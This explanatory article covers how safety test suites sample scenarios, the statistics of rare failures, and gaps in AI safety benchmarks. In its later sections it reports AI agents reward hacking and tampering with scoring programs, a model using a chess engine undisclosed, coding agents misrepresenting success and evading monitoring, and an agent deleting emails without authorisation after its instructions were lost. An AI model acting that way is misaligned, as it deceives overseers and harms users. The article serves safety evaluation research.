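# Scenario diversity and coverage of rare events in AI safety testing

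## What a scenario is and what a safety test samples

Safety testing of an AI system means running it through a set of situations, judging what it does in each, and drawing a conclusion about how it will behave in use. The set is always small compared with the number of situations the system will meet in use. A test suite may hold a few hundred or a few thousand situations, while people query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). A test is therefore a sample, and its value depends on what population it represents, how the tester picked the items, and what is missing. These questions are pressing for rare situations, because a small sample will usually miss situations that a large deployment will usually encounter.

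### Scenarios and the space they form

A scenario is a description of the situation an AI system faces: the request, the user, the tools and their state, and whatever happened before. Engineers who test automated vehicles have worked on this vocabulary for years. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reviews their usage, in which a scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes together with the actions and goals that connect them. The field also separates functional, logical and concrete scenarios. A functional scenario uses ordinary words (a car cuts in on a motorway), a logical one adds ranges for the speeds and distances, and a concrete one, the only kind a tester can run, fixes every number.

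The same idea applies to AI agents, programs in which a language model can act by calling tools. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) define each test in their benchmark of business tasks by five items: the starting state of the databases, the user's goal, the available tools, the behaviour of a simulated user who answers the agent's questions, and a set of hidden checks on the result. The first four make up the scenario, and the checks determine whether the agent passed.

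An invented case will help with the arithmetic. An online shop runs a support agent that can issue refunds. (Real benchmarks look much like this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes one of them, τ-bench, in which agents for a simulated shop and a simulated airline process refunds and change bookings under written policy rules.) Six factors describe the situations the shop's agent meets:

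| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Language | English, Spanish, German, Japanese |
| Request type | damaged item, wrong item, late parcel, double charge, change of mind |
| Tool state | current data, stale data, no response |
| Account state | open, suspended, closed |
| Conversation length | short, medium, long |
| Instructions to the agent | consistent, conflicting |

Multiplying these out gives 1,080 combinations. They form the agent's scenario space, the set of all scenarios that a chosen list of factors and values can describe. The table has no row for how the customer words the request or whether the customer is lying, so the scenarios don't vary in those ways. Li and colleagues made a similar choice by having their simulated users always cooperate and never change their minds about what they want.

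The agent's only fault is that it pays a refund the shop's policy forbids when a conversation has stale tool data, a closed account and conflicting instructions. Stale data occur in 1 in 1,000 conversations, closed accounts in 1 in 200 and conflicting instructions in 1 in 500, so if the three are independent, they occur together in about 1 in 100 million conversations. The agent handles 10 million conversations a day.

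Vehicle makers also limit the space of scenarios by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as certain road types, weather and speeds. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a filter that keeps irrelevant scenarios out of testing. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes writing such domains for AI systems in general, and observes that nobody had extended the concept much beyond attributes of roads and vehicles. A domain for the refund agent would be fairly easy to write, since it would cover only refund requests to one shop in four languages. A general chatbot has no obvious limits of this kind, because anyone can ask it about anything.

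### From responses to a failure rate

The scenario space is the set of scenarios that can happen. The deployment distribution is how often each one happens in real use. Software engineers call this distribution the operational profile. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a statement about a model's reliability means little without an operational profile, since two groups of users can run the same program and encounter its faults at very different rates. The test distribution is how often each scenario appears in a test suite.

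A failure is an output or action that is unsafe by the evaluator's stated criterion, and the grader is the person, program or model that applies the criterion. For agents, the grader should usually check more than the conversation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A grader for the refund agent would therefore check the payment records.

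Graders also make mistakes, which affect the score. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". Fixing the bugs and using a less restrictive setup around the model raised the score to 95%. Grading errors matter more when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags only one good response in 10,000 would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day on the refund agent's traffic. On days when the real failure occurred, it would be hidden among them.

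The suite's failure rate is then simple to compute. The tester runs *n* conversations, the grader gives each a 1 for a failure and a 0 otherwise, and the average of these verdicts is the rate. What it estimates takes a little more care. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that scenario *x* produces a failure when the model's output is sampled at random (the elicitation probability), *Q*(*x*) for the share of the suite that consists of scenario *x*, and *P*(*x*) for its share of deployment. With an accurate grader,

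$$\text{expected rate in the suite}=\sum_x Q(x)\,p(x), \qquad \text{rate in deployment}=\sum_x P(x)\,p(x).$$

Zhao writes the deployment sum for the simpler case of a deterministic program, where *p*(*x*) is always 0 or 1. The two sums describe the same system and differ only in their weights, which is enough to change the answer. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers measure it correctly but use different samples. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a customer there would see 90.7%.

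NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A benchmark score can mean either. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain, so some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Even the wider population may not match the deployment distribution, since questions similar to those in a benchmark may be quite unlike what customers type.

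Published safety scores rarely come with an explicit account of how they apply to deployment. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions. They recommend calling such a number an observed frequency and reserving "probability" for estimates that account for real conditions of use. That seems right, because a 2% failure rate on a suite describes only that suite until someone connects the test distribution *Q* to the deployment distribution *P*.

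### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare in deployment because *P*(*x*) is small or because *p*(*x*) is small. The refund agent's stale-data fault has a small *P*(*x*), since the input that triggers it is very unusual but always causes the failure. If the agent instead refunded ten times the price in one out of 50,000 responses to an ordinary request about a late parcel, the input would be common but *p*(*x*) would be small. A tester would have to repeat an ordinary scenario many thousands of times to find the late-parcel fault. That repetition would never reveal the stale-data fault, which requires a new scenario.

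Most safety evaluations vary the inputs and take one or a few responses to each. Angell and colleagues measured what this misses. They gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B generated one answer per request, using the most likely next word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

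Most of the effect is probably real, although the grader was itself a model and some of its flags may be false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 responses would, over 10,000 samples per request, flag about 63% of requests even if the model under test refused every time. But the same grader flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which suggests a much lower rate of false alarms, unless it misreads Llama's refusals more often than Olmo's.

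Agents also vary from run to run. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times, restoring the same starting state every time. The model Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% on all 20 attempts, so it had both passes and failures on more than three quarters of the tasks. The strongest model they tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks every time. These failures are far from rare, and most are failures to do the job properly, but they show that one run of a scenario isn't enough to establish whether the system handles it.

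The line between rare inputs and rare outputs depends on how finely the scenarios are described. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most dangerous rewording. This looks like a rare output if all the wordings count as one scenario, but like a rare input that often goes wrong if wording is a factor. Zhao advises picking a level of description, modeling how users actually vary within it, and counting that variation only once. The refund agent's six factors don't include wording, so any sensitivity to wording would appear as randomness in the output.

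### Three purposes, three samples

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends that evaluators start with the purpose of the test, because it shapes every later decision. In safety work the purpose is usually to find failures, to estimate how often they occur, or to support a claim that the system is safe enough. People often use one test suite for all three, which tends to work poorly.

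Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) describes a similar, older practice in software called debug testing. The sample is deliberately skewed towards cases where failures are likely. If 40 of 100 hostile prompts succeed, the 40% reflects the skill of the people who wrote the prompts as much as the safety of the system.

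Operational testing, as Frankl and colleagues describe it, estimates how often a system will fail in use. The tester draws inputs from the distribution expected in use and waits for failures to occur. This reveals fewer failures than testing designed to find faults, but the proportion of inputs that fail is an estimate of the real failure rate. Zhao illustrates the difference between counting faults and measuring reliability with Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

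Rare faults matter in AI safety, although the IBM example can suggest otherwise. Frankl and colleagues weigh a fault only by its contribution to the failure rate and say that they leave consequences out, but a safety tester may care more about one rare failure than a thousand common ones. A fault that appears about once every 5,000 years on one machine will also appear about 200 times a year across a million machines.

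A claim that a system is safe enough must state a limit on risk and the setting in which it applies. Safety engineers put such a claim in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "acceptably safe", which requires someone to decide what is acceptable. Zhao offers a hypothetical criterion for a support agent that answers billing questions: accept this version only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a serious failure. To meet it, the tester needs a random sample from the right customers, enough conversations for the upper confidence bound on the failure rate to fall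 below 2.5%, and a system that doesn't change after the test.

Even then, a random sample may contain none of the rare situations that would do the most damage. The safety argument must cover these with deliberate tests or other evidence, such as a cap on refunds that the payment system enforces whatever the agent does. Zhao notes that one testing campaign can serve several purposes if the tester oversamples the dangerous cases and then corrects for the oversampling.

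### Coverage, representativeness and diversity

Coverage is the share of a defined scenario space, or of its combinations of factor values, that a suite tests. Representativeness is how closely the test distribution matches the deployment distribution. Diversity is how much the scenarios in a suite differ from one another. "A good spread of tests" could describe any of these properties, but three small suites for the refund agent show how much they can differ.

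- **Good coverage only.** An engineer writes one scripted conversation with six blanks and fills them in all 1,080 ways. Coverage is complete. But a third of the tests involve closed accounts, against 1 in 200 real conversations, and every customer talks in the same words.
- **Good representativeness only.** The shop draws 500 conversations at random from last week's logs. The proportions are about right, and for that reason most of the sample is the same few everyday requests over and over. It will hold two or three closed accounts and, more likely than not, no stale data at all.
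- **Good diversity only.** A writer invents 30 conversations as unlike one another as possible: a customer who pastes in a lawyer's letter, a child on a parent's account, another company's AI agent asking on a customer's behalf. They touch at most 30 of the 1,080 combinations, and their proportions have nothing to do with the shop's traffic.

Only the scripted suite is sure to trigger the agent's fault. It does so in 60 of its 1,080 conversations, which gives a failure rate of 5.6%. That is more than five million times the rate customers would encounter if the three conditions are independent. The logs would almost certainly give a rate of zero. The writer would find the fault only if they happened to combine stale data, a closed account and conflicting instructions in the same conversation.

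## How rarity limits what a test can show

A sample of 500 conversations from the shop's logs would almost certainly contain no forbidden refund, although the refund agent does pay them. How much this result shows about the agent depends on how many conversations the tester ran and how many the agent will handle. If the agent's failure rate in deployment is *p* (the sum of *P*(*x*)*p*(*x*) over all scenarios), a test of *n* conversations will contain *np* failures on average, and *N* real conversations will contain *Np*. For the purposes of testing, a failure is rare when *np* is far below 1 and *Np* is not, which means it will probably be absent from the test but occur in deployment.

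For a test of 1,000 conversations and an agent that handles 10 million a day, the numbers look like this:

| Failure rate per conversation | Chance that the test shows a failure | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost certain | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | one every ten days |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | one every 270 years |

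The middle two rows are the rare failures. A team that ran ten million test conversations would easily find the first of them, so whether a failure is rare depends on the test and the deployment. Its rarity does not determine how much harm it does.

### A test with no failures

If every test conversation fails independently with probability *p*, all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large *p* could be before a clean result becomes surprising. Taking "surprising" to mean a 5% chance gives

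$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 500 clean conversations the upper limit is 0.6%, which on the refund agent's traffic would be 60,000 forbidden refunds a day. The shop's clean sample can't rule that out.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, a test of this size would reveal at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below 3/*n*, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. One failure among the *n* conversations raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and a grader that misses half of all failures doubles the limit.

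The rule also makes it hard for good systems to pass. An agent whose true failure rate equals the limit the tester wants to demonstrate will pass a zero-failure test only one time in twenty. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent needs a rate about thirty times lower than that limit.

Putting an upper limit on a failure rate is much cheaper than measuring it. When failures are rare and independent, their number varies from one test to the next with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number. A tester who observes *x* failures therefore knows the rate to within a relative margin of about 1.96/√*x* at 95% confidence. For a margin of 20%,

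$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{x}} = 0.2 \;\Rightarrow\; x = 96.$$

The tester needs about 100 failures, however rare they are, and collecting them takes about 100/*p* trials, roughly thirty times as many as the clean test.

If the refund agent's three conditions are independent, showing that its failure rate is no higher than the true 1 in 100 million takes 300 million clean conversations, a month of the shop's entire traffic. Measuring it to within 20% takes 9.6 billion, or more than two and a half years of traffic. (This particular agent would probably fail the clean test, since 300 million conversations would produce three forbidden refunds on average. For anyone who wants to fix the fault, that is the better outcome.)

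Software is easy to copy, so 300 million test conversations are physically possible. At a hypothetical one cent each, they would cost $3 million. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, so the shop would have to pay again whenever it changed the model or its instructions. If the grader wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 good responses, it would also raise about 30,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check every one before calling the result clean.

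### Conditions that share a cause

The figure of 1 in 100 million comes from multiplying three frequencies, which is correct only if the conditions occur independently. They may well not. Suppose a failed database update leaves old order data in place and sometimes also leaves two versions of the refund policy in the agent's instructions. The instructions might then conflict in one out of ten conversations with stale data, instead of the one in 500 that independence implies. The probability of the full combination becomes

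$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{200} = \frac{5}{10\text{ million}},$$

which is fifty times higher. The shop now pays five forbidden refunds a day.

The separate frequencies don't reveal this dependence, since none of them has changed. However, stale data and conflicting instructions now occur together in 1 in 10,000 conversations rather than 1 in 500,000. A log of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten such pairs, but most likely none if the two conditions were independent. The dependence is therefore easy to find if somebody thinks to count pairs. A shop that knows only the three separate frequencies can conclude only that the probability of the combination is between zero and 1 in 1,000, the frequency of the rarest condition. The top of that range is 10,000 forbidden refunds a day.

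Software engineers had the same problem with redundant programs. To make a critical system safer, they can have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote on the output. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system that runs once a second and in which each version fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. The paper also shows that experiments can't easily settle whether the versions fail independently, because showing that coincident failures are rare enough is as hard as showing that the whole system is reliable enough.

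Dependence between conversations can also make the test misleading. Suppose the shop's stale data all come from day-long outages, which happen once every 1,000 days on average. Stale data still affect 1 in 1,000 conversations in the long run, and if the other two conditions are independent, the failure rate is still 1 in 100 million. But the failures now occur only on outage days, about a hundred at a time. If the shop watches a month of traffic, or 300 million conversations, there is a 97% chance that it sees no outage and therefore no failures. By the rule of three, an agent with this failure rate should pass only 5% of the time. The rule assumes 300 million independent trials, but for this fault the month provides only 30, one for each day.

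The assumption is common in practice. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a worked example for automatic emergency brakes from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards in driving systems that work as designed. The example converts an acceptable rate of unnecessary braking into a required driving distance, assuming that these events are independent and occur at a constant rate per mile.

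Independence looks especially doubtful for AI agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models and recorded when they cheated to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. Testing agents one at a time could therefore greatly underestimate the failure rate of agents that read one another's work. Nor can 256 agents in one network be counted as 256 independent trials, because one early cheat can lead to many others.

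### Miles without a death

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Developers were then offering test-drive records as evidence of safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, which is the rule of three before rounding, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they do no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of about that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

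The benchmark death rate has risen slightly since then. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives the US road-safety agency's 2024 figure as 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the distance that must be driven without a death to about 252 million miles.

Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the RAND calculation, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Human drivers would be expected to cause 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was no evidence either way. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, and a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. Test driving cannot show the same for deaths, the rarest and worst outcome. The problem gets worse as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer of the events that testers need to count.

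Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, try to explain why developers have learned so little about dangerous cases from so many miles of driving. They distinguish two difficulties that people tend to confuse. The curse of dimensionality is that the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables describing them, so any data set becomes sparse. The curse of rarity is that almost all of the data contain no information about the event of interest, however few variables there are.

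Liu and Feng's mathematical argument concerns training. A neural network learns from an average over many samples, and if only dangerous moments contribute to the safety part of that average, the ordinary ones mostly add noise. Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the average, one that uses every sample and one that sets the contribution of the ordinary samples to zero. Both are correct on average. If the typical size of a contribution is the same in ordinary and dangerous moments, which they think plausible early in training, the variance of the first estimate is larger by a factor of one over the share of dangerous moments. With one dangerous moment in a million, a developer using the first estimate needs a million times as many samples for the same precision. Discarding the ordinary samples requires someone to define which moments were dangerous. That definition has to include more than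 crashes, since the network also has to learn from near misses that it handled well.

Rare failures and large scenario spaces are each manageable alone. The refund agent's fault is extremely rare, but its six factors make only 1,080 combinations, and a tester can run them all. When failures are common, the size of the space hardly matters, because the error of a random sample depends on *n* and *p*, not on how many factors describe each conversation. Testing becomes difficult when failures are rare and the space is large. With twenty more factors of three values each, such as wording, tone and attachments, the refund agent would have nearly 3.8 trillion combinations. Nobody could run them all, and random traffic would hardly ever produce the dangerous ones. The chance of finding a fault would then depend on how many factors must have particular values to trigger it. If the tester mixed all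 the values evenly, a fault that needs only three of the 26 factors would still appear in about one test in eighteen, but one that needs fifteen would probably go undetected.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed by drawing dangerous cases more often and then correcting for the oversampling. Liu and Feng warn that the variance of its estimates may grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most driving tests of this kind had been limited to short stretches of road with few other vehicles.

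### Very high reliability and prior evidence

Civil aviation has an even harder target, usually fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because it leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But the target is very hard to demonstrate by testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights would be expected to run for more than 1.1 million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines, before its first failure.

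Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove this limit. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and fixes, and 1,054 units after 130. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them reduces the failure rate less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to gain confidence that it hadn't was to run the program for a long time again.

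Both papers treat the observed failures, or their absence, as the main evidence, but testers usually know more than that. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine test results with evidence from design and verification. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a full probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which nobody can really justify in detail. The conservative version requires only a limited belief and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with it.

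Here is how it could work for the refund agent. Suppose a review of the payment system leaves an assessor 90% confident that forbidden refunds are impossible, with no opinion about the remaining 10%. The least favourable assumption is that the remaining 10% sits just above the highest acceptable rate, *p*₀, because an unsafe agent with that rate is the hardest one to expose. After *n* clean conversations, the assessor's confidence that the rate is acceptable is at least

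$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1\,e^{-np_0}},$$

which reaches 95% at *n* ≈ 0.75/*p*₀. That is a quarter of what the rule of three demands, or 75 million conversations rather than 300 million for a limit of 1 in 100 million. If the assessor starts at 50%, the requirement is 2.9/*p*₀, so the prior evidence saves almost nothing. Starting at 10% raises it to 5.1/*p*₀. Starting at 95% requires no testing at all, which makes it obvious how much weight the prior belief carries.

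The saving is real, but the 90% confidence has to be justified. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that relatively high prior confidence could bring the test distance for self-driving cars down to a feasible level, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* finds a substantial advantage where the design gives strong grounds to expect safety. The latter also notes that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of getting such grounds. For the refund agent, a payment system that refuses every refund to a closed account would be a much stronger reason for confidence than the language model's own good behaviour, and an engineer could check it by reading ordinary code.

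*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results may depend on one another, as they did in the shop's outages. Still, the pessimism of the early 1990s has held up fairly well. Littlewood and Strigini had already considered combining different kinds of evidence and concluded that this would raise the reliability one can demonstrate, but not by enough. More than thirty years later, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposals for shortening road tests. They found a substantial gap or weakness in each, and no alternative that could fully replace driving on real roads.

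### Many runs of few scenarios

So far *n* has counted independent draws from deployment, but test suites for AI agents rarely consist of such draws. A tester typically writes a few dozen scenarios and runs each several times. Counting every run as an independent draw would overstate *n*, because repeated runs of a scenario give evidence about that scenario but hardly any about scenarios nobody has run.

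Suppose a tester draws *k* scenarios at random from some large population and runs each one *m* times. The variance of the average failure rate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{km},$$

where τ² measures how much the elicitation probability differs between scenarios and σ² how much the result varies between runs of the same scenario. More runs shrink only the second term. Take an agent that always cheats in 4% of scenarios and never in the others. With 25 scenarios there is a 36% chance that the suite contains none of the bad ones, whether the tester runs each scenario five times or five thousand. Running 125 different scenarios once each takes as many runs as 25 scenarios five times each, and it lowers that chance to 0.6%. For something like the late-parcel fault, the choice would go the other way.

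How sharply neighbouring scenarios can differ is clear from a small experiment by Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*. The prompt told OpenAI's Astra model that it was taking a test of its chess ability against a strong chess program, and the model had access to a chess engine. It used the engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a short file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, and Astra used the engine in none of 5 runs. Five runs are few, but enough here: with 95% confidence, the chance of engine use was above 86% in the first scenario and below 45% in the second. Another thousand runs of the original prompt would not have predicted the change. (Hoang's own conclusion is that the original wording was ambiguous and that using the engine may not have been cheating at all, which is a problem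 with the criterion rather than the sample.)

The most prominent recent scores of this kind come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The scores range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

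Faisal describes these scores as percentages of scenarios, which can't be right, because one scenario out of 25 is already 4%. Gray Swan defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. A model would score 0.8%, as Astra did, if it cheated in one of five runs in a single scenario and never in the other 24, although Astra's cheating may have been more spread out. Adding one scenario in which Astra always cheated, as it always used the engine in Hoang's first test, would raise its score to 4.6%. Faisal also reports a wide interval for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8% around a score of 4.1%.

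The tracker's rates estimate each model's average tendency to cheat in these 25 scenarios, weighted equally. They are useful for comparing models, since all of them face the same tasks, and a gap as large as that between 0.8% and 62.8% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Small gaps are less reliable. The rates don't estimate how often a customer's agent will cheat, because Gray Swan's staff wrote the scenarios and their proportions aren't based on real use. The rates also can't rule out rare failures. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample from some population of tasks, a model that never cheated in any of them could still cheat every time in up to 11% of that population. If scenarios in the same environment are so similar that only the 11 environments count as independent, the figure is 24%.

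Real traffic can be used to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in actual use, at least among the people whose sessions are studied. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. About 2% contained a severe case of the agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of it evading monitoring. Each figure represents roughly 170 sessions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15% of its value if the sessions are independent and the grading is accurate. By the rule of three, a behaviour that appeared in none of the 8,600 sessions could still occur in as many as one in 2,900 sessions.

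## What current safety test suites leave out, and why

Every test suite contains scenarios that somebody chose, as Gray Swan's staff chose the 25 in the company's tracker. If no team thinks of a situation, or every team finds it too awkward to build, it goes untested. Several research groups have read large numbers of benchmarks (published test suites with a fixed scoring method that anyone can run on any model) and recorded what each one tests.

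### Known and unknown risks

The broadest audit is Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks with the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management tool that classifies a risk by whether testers are aware of it and whether anyone has evidence about how it occurs.

| Type of risk | Testers aware? | Understood? | Benchmarks | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
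| Known known | yes | yes | 170 | a customer asks outright for a forbidden refund |
| Known unknown | yes | no | 33 | a manipulative wording that nobody has tried yet |
| Unknown known | no | yes | 5 | stale data, familiar to database engineers but overlooked by safety testers |
| Unknown unknown | no | no | 2 | nobody can give one in advance |

The 170 benchmarks test predefined risks, mostly with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new instances of a familiar risk, for example with programs that keep altering a jailbreak prompt until it works. Five cover problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but safety testers have neglected, such as models that do worse on data unlike their training data. Only two search for unforeseen risks. One of them, LLMArena, has several agents interact, which can produce herding and other behaviour that nobody wrote a test for.

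These counts depend heavily on judgement. A fixed set of jailbreak prompts counts as a known known and a program that generates new ones as a known unknown, although both concern the same risk, so the matrix partly sorts benchmarks by how they search. The categories also shift over time. The other benchmark in the "unknown unknown" group, by Perez and colleagues, uncovered sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, but a sycophancy test written today would test a known risk.

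Two of the reviewers first compared their labels on ten benchmarks. The team then divided up the rest, a second person checked each label, and they settled disagreements by discussion. This catches slips, but it doesn't measure how often two people working separately would choose the same category. The sample also isn't random, because the team collected benchmarks by keyword search and stopped when further batches showed no new patterns. Yu and colleagues themselves call the counts indicative trends. Still, the imbalance is too large for coding errors to explain. If a quarter of the 170 benchmarks labelled known knowns belonged elsewhere, known knowns would still make up three fifths of the total.

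Only 34% of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out. (The paper describes this figure in two ways. The main text refers to risks that benchmarks "uncover", but the coding guide defines it as risks not covered, which fits the paper's examples better.)

### Gaps in tests of AI agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller audit that covers agents in more detail. It examined 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 and recorded whether each one tests each of ten risk categories as a main aim, in passing or not at all. Nine benchmarks test risks from interacting agents as a main aim, and seven do so for risks from an agent's memory. No benchmark tests robustness as a main aim, which includes whether an agent behaves the same way when a user rewords a request.

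One author made these assignments, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries. The paper warns that this figure probably overstates the coding's reliability, because the models saw the existing answers and may have been biased towards accepting them.

The auditors also found important situations missing inside the well-populated categories, such as cascading failures, in which an agent makes a mistake and other agents build on it. The refund agent might pass a wrong delivery status to a warehouse agent, which then ships a second parcel. The nine multi-agent benchmarks mostly concern collusion, leaks of private information and attacks. PsySafe comes closest to testing cascading failures. It gives some agents a malicious personality and measures whether dangerous conduct spreads through the group, but the spread starts with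 an attack rather than an ordinary mistake.

Researchers have since begun to fill this gap. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes experiments that insert factual errors early in a chain of agents and track whether later agents correct, preserve or amplify them. The main experiments ran chains of two and three agents 250 times each, and others used chains of five and seven. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes measuring how individual agents respond to errors and combining the results to predict how far errors will spread through the whole system. Even the seven-agent chains are far smaller than the 256-agent networks in which Vaid observed cheating spreading.

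The other gap is the loss of safety instructions during long sessions. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches that limit, the software around the agent replaces the earlier text with a summary. This process, called context compaction, may omit a safety instruction. In March 2026, none of the memory benchmarks tested for such omissions. The six devoted entirely to memory all covered attacks, such as planting false entries in an agent's records.

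Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, showed a failure that those benchmarks had missed. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) in which the summary kept the instruction. In a larger set of tests, summaries retained 17% of such instructions on average.

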